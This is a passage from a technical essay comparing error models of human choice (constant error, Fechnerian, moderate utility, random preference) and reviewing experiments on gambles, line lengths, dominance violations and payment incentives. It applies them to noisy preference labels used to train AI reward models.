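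Correlated noise is one source of this distance. If the noise on each of two options has standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, the noise on their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1−ρ)). With a value gap of 0.5 and σ = 1, a judge chooses the better option 64% of the time if the noise is uncorrelated and 87% of the time if the correlation is 0.9. Two drafts of one essay might have such correlated noise, because a judge in the mood to overrate the argument overrates it in both.

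The model replaces strong stochastic transitivity with a moderate version, in which the judge must choose A over C at least as often as the lower of the rates at which it chooses A over B and B over C. Suppose the gap is 2 between A and B and 1 between B and C, and both distances are 2, so the ratios of gap to distance are 1 and 0.5. The gap between A and C is then 3 and the distance between them is at most 4, so their ratio is at least 0.75, which is above the smaller of the other two.

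He and Natenzon also prove the converse. For any finite set of options, choice probabilities that satisfy a slightly stricter form of moderate transitivity fit the formula for some choice of u, d and F. A researcher can therefore test the whole model without knowing how to measure similarity. The test is still demanding, because with five options the moderate version rules out more than 16 in every 17 of the ways to rank the pairs from most to least lopsided that weak stochastic transitivity allows. Their examples include an experiment by Tversky and Russo in which, for the same difference in area, people identified the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the shapes were alike and 67% when they were not.

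### Preferences drawn afresh each time

The models so far give each person one valuation. Loomes and colleagues credit the alternative, random preference, to a 1963 proposal by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A person has several preference orders, perhaps one for each mood. She draws one at random whenever she chooses, and follows it without error:

P(A over B) = the total probability of the orders that rank A above B

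A judge might care most about accuracy on some days, brevity on others and tone on the rest, each with probability 1/3. Suppose accuracy ranks three answers A, B, C; brevity ranks them B, C, A; and tone ranks them C, A, B. She then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These probabilities violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although she follows a consistent order on any given day. She can label the same pair differently on two days without either label being a mistake, and there is no single ranking to recover from her choices.

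Three people, each with one fixed order, would produce the same totals. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, use this case to show that no form of stochastic transitivity necessarily holds when different people's choices are pooled. A cycle in pooled labels is therefore not evidence that any judge is inconsistent. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of labels for these pairs would give all three answers the same score. It would therefore predict a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in each pair, even though the labels favor one answer two to one.

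Random preference still limits what the labels can look like. If a judge chooses A over B with probability p and B over C with probability q, then orders that rank A above B above C have a total probability of at least p + q − 1. All of these rank A above C, so

P(A over C) ≥ p + q − 1

With p and q both at 2/3, the minimum is 1/3, the value in the example. With both at 0.80, it is 0.60, so no cycle can occur. This condition does still apply to pooled choices, because, as McCausland and colleagues explain, if pooled choices violate it, at least one person's choices must violate it too. The other three models also satisfy it, provided that the error rate in the constant-error model is below one half, so a clear violation would count against all four.

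With more than two options, random preference predicts the bus example correctly. The commuter ranks the car first on half of her mornings, and on the others she ranks both buses above it, in either order. Both random preference and Luce's model imply regularity, meaning that adding an option can't raise the probability of choosing an existing one. Some context effects violate regularity.

### What to look for in the data

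| Model | Same pair shown twice | Strong stochastic transitivity | Weak stochastic transitivity | Choosing a dominated option | A over C, if A over B and B over C are both 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | Equal switching on every pair | Holds, as a tie | Holds | As common as any other error | 0.80 |
| Fechnerian, logistic | Less switching as the value gap grows | Holds | Holds | Common if it is only slightly worse | 0.94 |
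| Fechnerian, normal | Less switching as the value gap grows | Holds | Holds | Common if it is only slightly worse | 0.95 |
| Moderate utility | Less switching as the gap grows or the distance shrinks | Can fail | Holds | Can be rare even if it is only slightly worse | 0.80 or more |
| Random preference | More switching as the orders become more evenly split | Can fail | Can fail | Never | 0.60 or more |

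In a constant-error model with e = 0.1, a person who sees the same pair twice switches their choice 18% of the time, whatever the pair. In a Fechnerian model, the switching rate falls from 50% when the two options are equally good to nearly zero when one is much better.

Separating Fechnerian noise from random preference takes more carefully chosen pairs. Suppose a person chooses between a certain £50 and a coin toss that pays £49 or £51, and then between the £50 and a coin toss that pays nothing or £100. Both coin tosses pay £50 on average. Under expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the average utility of their prizes, anyone who dislikes risk prefers the certain £50 in both cases, and anyone who likes risk prefers both coin tosses. If a person draws one of these two attitudes to risk at random, she therefore chooses the £50 equally often in both cases. A Fechnerian model predicts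 that a risk-averse person will choose it more often against the riskier coin toss, because the difference in value is larger. Wilcox finds this pattern in an experiment by John Hey, but concedes that it counts only against random preference combined with expected utility, since other theories of what people want could reconcile random preference with the data.

Dominated options also help tell the models apart. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Loomes and colleagues give the example of two gambles that each offer a 50% chance of €20. If they don't pay €20, one pays five cents and the other pays nothing. Every sensible preference order ranks five cents above nothing, so under random preference nobody chooses the dominated gamble. Under a Fechnerian model, people could choose the dominated gamble almost half the time because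 the value gap is tiny. Moderate utility can avoid this prediction because the two gambles are nearly identical, so the distance between them is also tiny. For AI answers, a comparable pair would be two copies of one text, one with a misspelled word.

People rarely choose plainly dominated gambles, which Loomes and colleagues count as evidence for random preference. Wilcox is not persuaded, because people may notice dominance at a glance and skip the noisy valuation. A modeller can add that step to a Fechnerian model that already has a tremble, without adding any parameters, so that people choose dominated options only when they tremble. Wilcox also argues that success on such easy pairs reveals little about how a model will do on pairs that involve real trade-offs. His objection seems logically right to me, but the plain Bradley–Terry model has no such step and so still makes the wrong prediction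 about dominated gambles.

Butler and colleagues designed a test, which avoids dominance, of a version of the Fechnerian model in which each gamble has its own level of noise, whatever it is compared with. People compared each of two gambles, one safe and one risky, with a series of rising cash sums. The more gradually their choices shifted from a gamble to the cash as the sums rose, the noisier the gamble. The researchers then replaced the cash with a series of improving long shots. Under this model, the same gamble should be noisier in both series, but the risky gamble was noisier against cash and the safe one was noisier against long shots. Random preference can reproduce this reversal, because a change in someone's attitude to risk matters most when the two options differ in risk.

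Researchers using these tests see only choices, so they have to estimate the preferences and the errors together. Carbone and Hey combined nine theories of preference with both constant error and normal Fechnerian noise, fitted them to the choices of 80 people, and found that neither error model was best for everyone. According to *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008), the error model may matter far more for predicting new choices than the theory of preference does.

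### Random flips on top of a choice model

Benchmarks often combine two of these models by generating labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, or assuming that the labels follow it, and then flipping some at random. The resulting labels no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, flipping 10% of the labels changes each of the earlier Luce probabilities to 0.8 times its old value plus 0.1.

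| Pair | Before flips | Odds | After flips | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 4 | 0.74 | 2.85 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 4 | 0.74 | 2.85 |
| A over C | 0.941 | 16 | 0.853 | 5.8 |

In data that follow Luce's model, the odds on the first two pairs multiply to give the odds on the third. After the flips, that product is 8.1, but the odds on the third pair are 5.8. A reward model can match the labels on any one of these pairs, but no set of three scores can match all three. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts about 0.72, 0.72 and 0.87. It still ranks the answers correctly, but it understates the close preferences and overstates the distant one.

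The flipped data remain Fechnerian because each probability still rises with the value gap. Only the shape of F has changed, which now runs from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of from 0 to 1. Strong stochastic transitivity therefore still holds under random flips at any rate below one half. If human labels clearly violate it, random flips added to a Bradley–Terry model can't explain the violation, whatever the rate.

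The narrower range can also be used to check corrections that assume a known flip rate, such as the one by Chowdhury and colleagues. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, at most 90% of the labels on any pair can agree, apart from sampling variation. If a developer assumes a 10% flip rate for labels that were never flipped, the correction gives the third pair a probability of (0.941 − 0.1)/0.8, or 1.05, which is impossible.

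Such checks need a lot of data. Even with the gap between 8.1 and 5.8, the difference in log odds would reach twice its standard error only with about 660 independent labels on each of the three pairs. Estimates for individual people are harder still. Wilcox simulated people with fixed preferences and fitted models to 100 choices from each. Even the correct model typically explained barely a tenth of the variation between people in a new set of 50 choices, whereas their true choice probabilities could have explained 60% or 70%. Preference datasets usually contain only a few labels per pair, often from different judges, so a test on them has to pool many pairs and many people. Pooling can create violations of stochastic transitivity that no single judge would show.

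## Repeated-choice experiments on how difficulty changes the error rate

People who face the same two gambles twice often choose differently the second time. Loomes and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1951 and put the usual rate of switching at 15% to 30%. Wilcox notes that people often switch even when only minutes separate the two choices and nothing relevant to the decision has changed.

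If each person had a fixed preference and random flips caused all the switching, these rates would imply that 8% to 18% of choices were errors, which is within the range of flip rates used in AI benchmarks. But these figures are averages over very different pairs, and the share of people who make a mistake ranges from almost none on some pairs to most on others.

### Gambles that are plainly worse

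The clearest evidence against an equal error rate comes from Loomes and Sugden's *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (1998). They had 92 people make each of 45 choices between gambles twice. In 40 of the pairs, neither gamble dominated the other, so the choice was a matter of taste. In the other five, one gamble was plainly better, usually because it had a 5% higher chance of the best prize and a 5% lower chance of the worst.

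On the ordinary pairs, people switched in 676 of 3,680 cases (18.4%). A random flip rate of about 10% would produce that much switching. At that rate, people would have taken the plainly worse gamble about 94 times in the 920 choices that included one, but they took it 13 times (1.4%).

The 1.4% is probably the better estimate of how often these people chose by mistake, because those pairs had a right answer. Flips at that rate alone would cause switching on only 2.8% of pairs, so most of the switching on ordinary pairs needs another explanation.

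The value gap, at least in its simplest form, does not explain why people made fewer errors when one gamble was plainly worse. If the prizes are £20 and nothing, moving a 5% chance from the worst prize to the best adds only £1 to a gamble's expected value. The difference in expected value was mostly smaller in these pairs than in the ordinary ones, so a Fechnerian model would predict at least as many errors on them. With normally distributed noise, the 10% error rate on ordinary pairs corresponds to a value gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, and the 1.4% rate on pairs with a plainly worse gamble to about 2.2. The pairs with the smaller differences in money would therefore need a value gap about 1.7 times as large.

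This argument is not conclusive, because expected value only approximates what a gamble is worth to someone. If the riskier gamble in an ordinary pair pays more on average, a dislike of risk can cancel the difference and leave the person close to indifferent, so ordinary pairs could be closer in value than they look. But the argument shows that a modeller can't infer the error rate from the difference in money.

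Loomes and Sugden found problems with all three models they tested. The constant-error model generally did badly, and the Fechnerian model predicted too many choices of plainly worse gambles. The random-preference model predicted no such choices, so it could not account for the 13 that participants made.

The obvious fix is to add a small tremble to random preference. In *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) fitted combinations of the three error models to the choices of two groups of 46 people, who each faced 90 problems, the same numbers as in the 1998 experiment. Random preference with a tremble fitted best when combined with a theory in which the weight people give to a prize depends on its rank among the possible prizes. In this model, a person's preferences vary from one choice to the next, and true slips are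 a small addition.

The flip rates in AI benchmarks look high compared with these results. The 5% that Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model is already more than three times the rate at which people took plainly worse gambles. Annotators may well slip more often than paid volunteers reading two short gambles, since they have to read long answers. But the experiment suggests that a switching rate of 20% or 30% is poor evidence that people flip at random nearly that often.

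### Which line is longer?

Researchers who study gambles have to infer what people prefer. Duffy and Smith (2023), in *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, avoided that problem by paying people according to the length of the line they picked, so the longer line was always the right answer. The 119 participants each judged 60 pairs of lines twice, making 14,280 choices in total. They could see only one line at a time but could switch between the two as often as they liked.

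The error rate fell steadily as the difference in length grew. The table shows the percentage of wrong choices for three lengths of the longer line, in pixels.

| Difference in pixels | Longer line 160 | Longer line 240 | Longer line 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 49% | 51% |
| 3 | 34% | 36% | 45% |
| 5 | 24% | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| 15 | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| 20 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
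| 30 | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |
| 40 | 0% | 0.4% | 3% |

People were guessing when the difference was one pixel and were almost never wrong when it was 40 pixels, so no single flip rate comes close to describing these data.

The same difference was also harder to see between longer lines. A gap of 10 pixels produced twice as many errors when the longer line measured 320 pixels as when it measured 160. The proportional difference predicts the errors much better. Pairs of 150 and 160 pixels, 225 and 240, and 300 and 320 all have the same ratio, and people got them wrong 10.5%, 8.4% and 9.2% of the time. The results therefore fit a Fechnerian model well if value rises with the logarithm of length, and less well if it rises with length itself. In a simulation that derives errors from value gaps, the choice of scale therefore determines which pairs are hard.

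Duffy and Smith also tested strong stochastic transitivity, which every Fechnerian model implies. Their pairs formed 56 sets of three lines, and 54 satisfied it. In one of the two exceptions, people chose a 236-pixel line over a 232-pixel line 71% of the time, but chose a 238-pixel line over the same 232-pixel line only 68% of the time. With 238 choices per pair, a difference that small can easily arise by chance. Duffy and Smith simulated their experiment 100 times with noise that satisfies the condition exactly, and 54 out of 56 was the most common result.

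The experiment was less successful at identifying the exact shape of the noise. The logistic model fitted better than the normal one in 17 of 18 comparisons. In simulations, the method picked the right shape at least 92% of the time, but the simulated people were identical, unlike the real ones. When the models let both skill and any bias toward the left or right line vary from person to person, the logistic model's advantage nearly disappeared. Pooling skilled and unskilled judges can produce extra errors on easy pairs, which make the logistic model fit better, so the experiment only weakly supports the Bradley–Terry formula over its normal counterpart.

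### Noise that depends on the comparison

Lines differ in one respect, so every pair calls for the same kind of judgement, but gambles differ in both prizes and probabilities, and the difficulty depends on which two gambles a person compares.

Butler and colleagues showed this with 138 people, who made every choice at least three times. In each choice, people could take a bet or an alternative, which was either cash or a small chance of £60. Everyone was offered a risky bet with a 25% chance of £40. Everyone was also offered a safer bet on £10, with a 90% chance of winning for half of the group and a 65% chance for the other half. The table gives the percentage of choices in which people took the bet.

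| Bet | Against £4 | Against £8 | Against a 10% chance of £60 | Against a 20% chance of £60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of £40 | 58% | 30% | 93% | 38% |
| 90% chance of £10 | 83% | 34% | 82% | 66% |
| 65% chance of £10 | 51% | 7% | 85% | 61% |

When the cash rose from £4 to £8, people chose the 90% bet 49 percentage points less often and the risky bet 28 points less often. When the chance of winning £60 doubled, choices of the 90% bet fell by only 16 points and choices of the risky bet fell by 55. This reversal is evidence against giving each gamble its own fixed level of noise.

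These are group figures, which can change less sharply simply because the group's members have different tastes. Butler and colleagues therefore looked at each person's repeated choices. In both halves of the sample, more than 70% of people showed the same reversal and fewer than 15% showed the opposite. Three repetitions are too few to draw a full curve for one person, but the imbalance is far too large to be due to chance.

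Wilcox proposes a model in which people judge the value gap relative to the range between the best and worst prizes in the pair. A £2 gap then looks larger when the prizes range from nothing to £10 than when they range from nothing to £40. This explains why choices involving the safe bets were more sensitive to cash, but it can't explain the reversal, because every comparison with a long shot has the same range, from nothing to £60.

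Butler and colleagues found two models that could reproduce the whole pattern, but lacked the evidence to choose between them. One was random preference. The other, by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, measures each gamble against the best gamble that both options dominate, so the baseline changes from pair to pair.

A simpler description of the same results is that people compare options more precisely when the options are similar. A 90% chance of £10 is a lot like cash, so people can compare the two fairly precisely. A 25% chance of £40 is more like a small chance of £60 than like cash. This description also fits Tversky and Russo's finding that people judge the areas of rectangles more accurately when the shapes are alike.

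Similarity between options may also affect what people prefer, not just how reliably they express it. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014), in *Testing for independence while allowing for probabilistic choice*, studied independence, a principle of expected utility theory. It implies, for example, that someone who prefers a guaranteed £30 to an 80% chance of £40 should also prefer a 25% chance of £30 to a 20% chance of £40, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities cut to a quarter. Adding random noise to a theory that includes independence would not produce most people's departures from it, and the results pointed toward similarity effects. In the example, 25% and 20% look much alike, so a person might decide by the prizes.

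For preference labels, this means a noise level measured on one kind of pair may not apply to another. Giving each judge or even each answer its own noise level would not solve that problem.

### When most people choose the worse option

So far the errors have pulled choices toward an even split. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum devised pairs of gambles in which most people choose the worse one. Here is a version with 20 lottery tickets, one of which is drawn at random:

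| Gamble | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Better | 18 tickets pay £96, 1 pays £14, 1 pays £12 |
| Worse | 17 tickets pay £96, 1 pays £90, 2 pay £12 |

The first gamble is better because it pays at least as much as the second on every ticket. Both pay £96 on tickets 1 to 17. The first gamble pays £96 on ticket 18 and £14 on ticket 19, while the second pays £90 and £12. Both pay £12 on ticket 20. The first gamble's expected value is only 40p higher.

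Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, gave this choice and a close variant to people recruited online. On the first attempt, 68% chose the worse gamble in one and 71% in the other. When a separate group saw the first choice with the tickets already lined up, only 18% chose the worse gamble.

The lined-up version is much easier, even though it has more entries to read (four for each gamble instead of three). The amount of information is therefore a poor guide to difficulty here. Difficulty seems to depend on whether the layout lets people compare corresponding entries.

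Birnbaum's explanation is that people give weight to each entry in the list, not just to its probability, so splitting one entry into two gives that outcome more total weight. In the compact layout, the worse gamble lists two large prizes and one small one, while the better gamble lists one large prize and two small ones, so the layout makes the worse gamble look more attractive to most people.

Random error can't explain an error rate above one half, because pure guessing would produce the wrong answer only half the time. *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance* (Bruner, 2008) attributes this argument to Birnbaum and a colleague, who made it in 1998. Any Fechnerian model that gives the better gamble a higher value has the same limit, however noisy it is.

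People who preferred the worse gamble generally mistook it for the better one. In a second experiment with 1,998 people, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked one group which gamble they preferred and which was more likely to yield a better outcome. Before any training, 305 of the 395 people in that group preferred the worse gamble, and 294 of those 305 also said it was more likely to turn out better. Another group could say they were indifferent, but only 17 of 401 did.

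The usual checks on annotation would miss errors of this kind. One group of 402 people received no training and faced the same choice again after a pause, with the positions of the gambles swapped between repetitions. In two of these later repetitions, 219 people chose the worse gamble both times, 88 chose the better one both times and 95 switched. That is a switching rate of 24%, which is well within the ordinary range. If the errors were random flips, this rate would imply that 14% of the choices were wrong, but the actual figure was 66%.

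If each judge independently has a 66% chance of choosing the worse gamble, taking a majority vote of five judges would raise the error rate to about 78%.

The value gap doesn't help identify these pairs. If a developer knew the true values and dropped the pairs with close ones, that would remove some of the least reliable labels, such as those for a gap of 40p in £87. It would also remove some of the most reliable, because many of the pairs on which people made almost no errors in the 1998 experiment were close in value too.

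### Practice

Practice reduces errors on Birnbaum's pairs, but slowly. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, had 100 students work through the same block of 40 choices an average of about 30 times. Each block contained two versions of the disguised pair. Women chose the worse gamble 68% of the time in their first block and 50% in their last, while men did so 59% and 43% of the time.

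The researchers showed similar pairs twice in a block, which let them separate two sources of wrong choices. Their model gives each person a true preference, which may be for the worse gamble, and then lets each choice flip with a probability that depends on the type of pair. People who hold the wrong preference tend to choose wrongly both times, whereas flips make people switch their choice. The table includes two pairs with an intermediate gamble, which ranks between the better and worse gambles and pays $96 with a 90% chance and $12 otherwise.

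| Pair | Wrong choices, first block | Wrong choices, last block | True preference for the worse gamble, first and last | Flip rate, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better against worse, lined up | 4.5% | 10.5% | 0%, 0% | 6%, 12% |
| Better against intermediate | 32% | 21% | 20%, 13% | 20%, 11% |
| Intermediate against worse | 60.5% | 41.5% | 65%, 39% | 16%, 11% |
| Better against worse, disguised | 63.5% | 46.5% | 75%, 44% | 23%, 19% |

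In the first block, the flip rate on the disguised pair was nearly four times the rate on the lined-up version of the same choice. So the errors that remain after accounting for mistaken preferences are spread unevenly across the pairs. By the end, the share of wrong choices on the disguised pair had fallen below half, but an estimated 44% of people still truly preferred the worse gamble.

Repeating a choice once seems to have no effect on the error rate. In the 2025 study, the untrained group chose the worse gamble 65% of the time at first and 66% after a short pause. Training lowered the rate a little, from 70% to 59%, among people who switched the display back and forth between the compact and lined-up versions. The researchers had designed this training to make it obvious that the two versions were equivalent, but most people still chose the worse gamble immediately afterwards.

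In some of the experiments, plain slips, or trembles, became rarer as people made more choices. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden found this decline, and the results of Butler and colleagues agree, though their numbers are tiny. Some of Butler and colleagues' pairs included a plainly worse bet, such as a 90% chance of £10 against a certain £10. People took the worse bet about ten times in 276 choices in the first round, four times in the second and three in the third.

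In other cases, errors became more common. In the line experiment, accuracy fell by about 0.03 percentage points with each trial, or between three and four points over the whole session. Birnbaum's students went from 9 mistakes in 200 choices on the lined-up pair at the start to 21 by the end. Boredom or haste could explain both results. An annotator who labels pairs all day might likewise get better at the difficult ones and careless with the easy ones.

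Changes of this kind also make noise harder to measure. When Butler and colleagues offered the risky bet against £6, 27% of people took the bet the first time, 46% the second and 46% the third. Some of the switching between the first two rounds must therefore be a shift towards the bet, which the usual calculation would count as random error. Birnbaum and colleagues tested individual students and also found significant violations of the assumption that each repetition is an independent draw with the same probabilities.

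### Response time as a sign of difficulty

The time a judge takes to choose might show how hard she found a pair, which the label doesn't. Psychologists have reported since at least 1911 that people take longer over closer decisions. In Duffy and Smith's experiment, each extra pixel of difference between the lines shortened a choice by about 0.13 seconds, so people spent about five seconds longer on pairs that differed by one pixel than on pairs that differed by 40. They also went back and forth between the lines more often when the difference was smaller.

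Wrong choices took longer than right ones, even for pairs of lines with the same length and the same difference in length. The extra time averaged roughly one second, falling from over two seconds at the start of the session to almost nothing by the end. Duffy and Smith warn that the estimates in seconds may partly reflect differences between people or pairs that they did not control for. When they used the logarithm of response time, they found the same result and no sign of this problem.

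With Birnbaum's gambles, by contrast, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that people who chose the better gamble tended to take longer than those who chose the worse one, perhaps because they stopped to check. One would expect this if the layout makes the wrong answer look obvious.

Discarding slow labels would therefore improve the line data, because the slow choices there are mostly the close and mistaken ones. On the disguised gambles, it would tend to remove the correct labels and keep the errors. Response time can show that a judge found a pair difficult, but a misled judge may not find it difficult.

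## Experiments on whether higher stakes reduce errors

People might make fewer mistakes when more depends on the choice, but "stakes" can mean either the value gap, which is how much better one option is than the other, or what the judge personally gains by being right. When people choose between gambles and keep the winnings, the two rise together. They can differ when someone judges on behalf of others. An annotator may be paid the same whether or not she notices a wrong dose in a medical answer, even though the difference in value to a patient is large.

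With random flips, the error rate depends on neither kind of stakes. In a Fechnerian model, it depends on the value gap but not on the judge's reward. The reward is central to a third theory, rational inattention, which *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) defines as choosing what information to gather so as to maximise the expected payoff minus the cost of the information. The cost can be time or mental effort, so a rationally inattentive judge stops looking when the expected gain from a closer look is smaller than its cost.

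The most common version, the Shannon model, makes the cost proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be right, the right one earns R, the wrong one earns nothing, and κ is the cost of a unit of information. Then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R/κ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with R/κ in place of the score difference. The table shows how the error rate changes in each model when one kind of stakes doubles and the other stays fixed.

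| Model | Value gap rises from 1 to 2 | R/κ rises from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at 10% | Stays at 10% | Stays at 10% |
| Logistic Fechnerian | Falls from 27% to 12% | No change |
| Rational inattention (Shannon) | No change | Falls from 27% to 12% |

### Paying for accuracy

Dean and Neligh showed 52 students screens of 100 balls and asked whether 49 or 51 of the balls were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. A correct answer was worth a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40, though only one randomly chosen question counted for payment.

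Accuracy rose only from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, which was 19 times as large. Under the Shannon model, 67% accuracy at the lowest reward implies a κ of about 7, which would make people almost perfect at the highest. Pooling people with different values of κ can produce some of this shortfall. But when Dean and Neligh compared reward levels within individuals, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the model predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons and significantly faster in only eight.

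The Shannon model also doesn't account for how hard the answers are to tell apart. If people have to say whether more than 50 balls are red, it predicts as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60. In a separate experiment with 23 people, mistakes were more common when the number of red balls was near 50. A realistic error model therefore needs to include both the reward and the difficulty of the comparison.

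In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, people saw a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls. They could take a certain 50 points, or a bet that paid slightly more than 50 if 51 balls were red and clearly less if 49 were. Counting could gain them at most five points, so they had little reason to do it. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. On screens with 51 red balls, the share choosing the original bet rose from 28% to 56%. The new option made counting worthwhile, and people who counted 51 red balls learned that the original bet was the best choice. Luce's model and random preference both rule out such an increase, unless the new option also changes what people know.

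Whether pay improves accuracy depends on the task. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed several experiments to see whether people's accuracy was fixed or rose with the reward. The percentages below are calculated from the choices and payoffs reported in the paper. For the dot and angle tasks, the percentages compare the lowest and highest quarters of the rewards.

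| Task | Accuracy at low reward | Accuracy at high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Are 49 or 51 balls red? | 67% | 75% |
| Are three or four of seven equations correct? | 83% | 84% |
| Are there more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes? | 63% | 68% |
| How many dots are there, from 38 to 42? | 48% | 71% |
| Which of five sizes is this angle? | 45% | 44% |

The same 81 people did the last two tasks. Counting again improves reliability, but looking longer at an angle seems to help little. People already got most of the equations right, so there was less room for improvement.

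The shapes task is the closest of these to paid annotation, because its participants were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Their accuracy was 63% when a correct answer earned one point towards a $10 prize, 66% at two points and 69% at sixteen, with no further gain at 32. Accuracy rose more with the reward on easier versions of the task, so extra pay may help least on the hardest comparisons.

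### What extra effort can fix

These recent results fit an older pattern. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much people earned for good performance. Higher pay most often had no effect on average performance, though it often made responses less scattered. Introducing a small reward made a difference more often than increasing a small reward did. They counted results from a non-random collection of studies and did not pool the data, so some of the "no effect" results may come from experiments too small to detect an effect.

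Camerer and Hogarth explain the pattern by comparing thinking to production, which needs both labour and capital. Pay can buy labour, meaning attention and persistence, but it can't supply capital, meaning the skill or method a problem requires, at least not within an hour. In one memory experiment, people recalled 55% of words worth five cents each and 18% of words worth one cent. But when people had to predict which students had won honours, payment made them slightly worse. They had been given a simple formula that would have been right 70% of the time on its own. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and were right 66% of the time, while paid participants tended to abandon it for their own judgement and were right 63% of the time.

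Earlier experiments on cognitive biases compared small payments with none, or with even smaller ones. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases* (2023). They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that people commonly get wrong, with a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income. Each student also worked on a different type of problem for flat pay before learning of any bonus.

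Some problems have a tempting wrong answer that is easy to check. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Other problems require a method. For example, if 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but is also positive for 9.6% of healthy women, then a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having cancer. People usually guess far too high because they neglect how rare the disease is. In a third type of problem, people choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule has been broken.

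| Problem | Flat pay | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting wrong answer | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Rare disease, given as probabilities | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Rare disease, given as counts with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card rule, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card rule, about under-age drinking | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The table shows the share of correct answers. Of the differences between the two bonuses, only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than three or four percentage points on the two abstract problems, but gains of up to 14 to 18 points are possible on the more intuitive problems. The larger bonus also failed to reduce anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it.

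The students tried harder for $130, spending 39% longer on the problems. But across the experiment, each extra minute was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that these biases arise mostly because people lack the right way to look at the problem, and they see their results as evidence against theories that explain biases as a rational way to save effort. I find this convincing for the abstract problems. Presenting the card rule as a question about drinking raised the success rate by 40 percentage points at the $1.30 bonus, far more than multiplying the bonus by a hundred did.

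### Payment and preference reversals

The problems in Nairobi had right answers, but payment might also affect choices that depend on taste. Economists have argued about this since Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals in 1971. Someone offered a 97% chance of £8 or a 31% chance of £32 may choose the safer bet and yet put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal is much rarer, according to Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*

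David Grether and Charles Plott tested in 1979 whether preference reversals would persist in better-controlled experiments, including some with real payment. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals persisted. Grether and Plott concluded that payment made them stronger, but Braga doubts this because the conclusion depends on a questionable measure of reversals.

Reversals don't by themselves show that a person's preferences change between choosing and pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a simple error model in which a share p of people truly prefer the safer bet, each choice is wrong with probability r, and the two prices are in the wrong order with probability s. The usual reversal then exceeds the opposite one by

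(2p − 1)(s − r)

Suppose 80% of people prefer the same bet (p = 0.8), and people make errors in 10% of choices (r = 0.1) and 30% of pricing tasks (s = 0.3). The usual reversal then occurs in 23% of cases and the opposite one in 11%. Random errors alone can therefore produce a lopsided pattern if people make more errors in pricing than in choosing and most prefer the same bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic rejected this model for their own data. However, *Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2010) reanalysed existing experiments and found that the model fits well when the payment scheme makes it best for people to state their true prices. Overall reversal rates had changed little with payment, so payment may have changed the type of error without much changing its frequency, and a noise rate would not show that.

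Repetition in a market had a clearer effect on the reversal rate. Collins and James credit James Cox and Grether with reducing reversals. In *The preference reversal phenomenon* (1996), auctions and individual pricing gave similar results in the first round but different results by the fifth. Both used incentives, so payment alone can't explain the difference.

### Flat pay and preference labels

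The experiments suggest treating lapses of attention separately from biases. Suppose a judge guesses on a share λ of pairs and otherwise gives her considered opinion, which is correct with probability c. Then

P(correct) = (1 − λ)c + λ/2

Better pay might reduce λ without changing c. The table shows how this would affect an ordinary pair and a pair that misleads most people who look at it carefully.

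| Pair | c | Correct labels if λ = 20% | Correct labels if λ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Misleading | 30% | 34% | 31% |

More attention makes the labels on the misleading pair slightly worse, because guesses are right half the time and considered opinions only 30% of the time. With more attention, two such judges would also agree more often on both pairs, so a rise in agreement after a pay increase does not prove that the labels have improved. In Nairobi, success rates on both abstract problems fell with the larger bonus, as expected from this calculation, but the drops could be due to chance.

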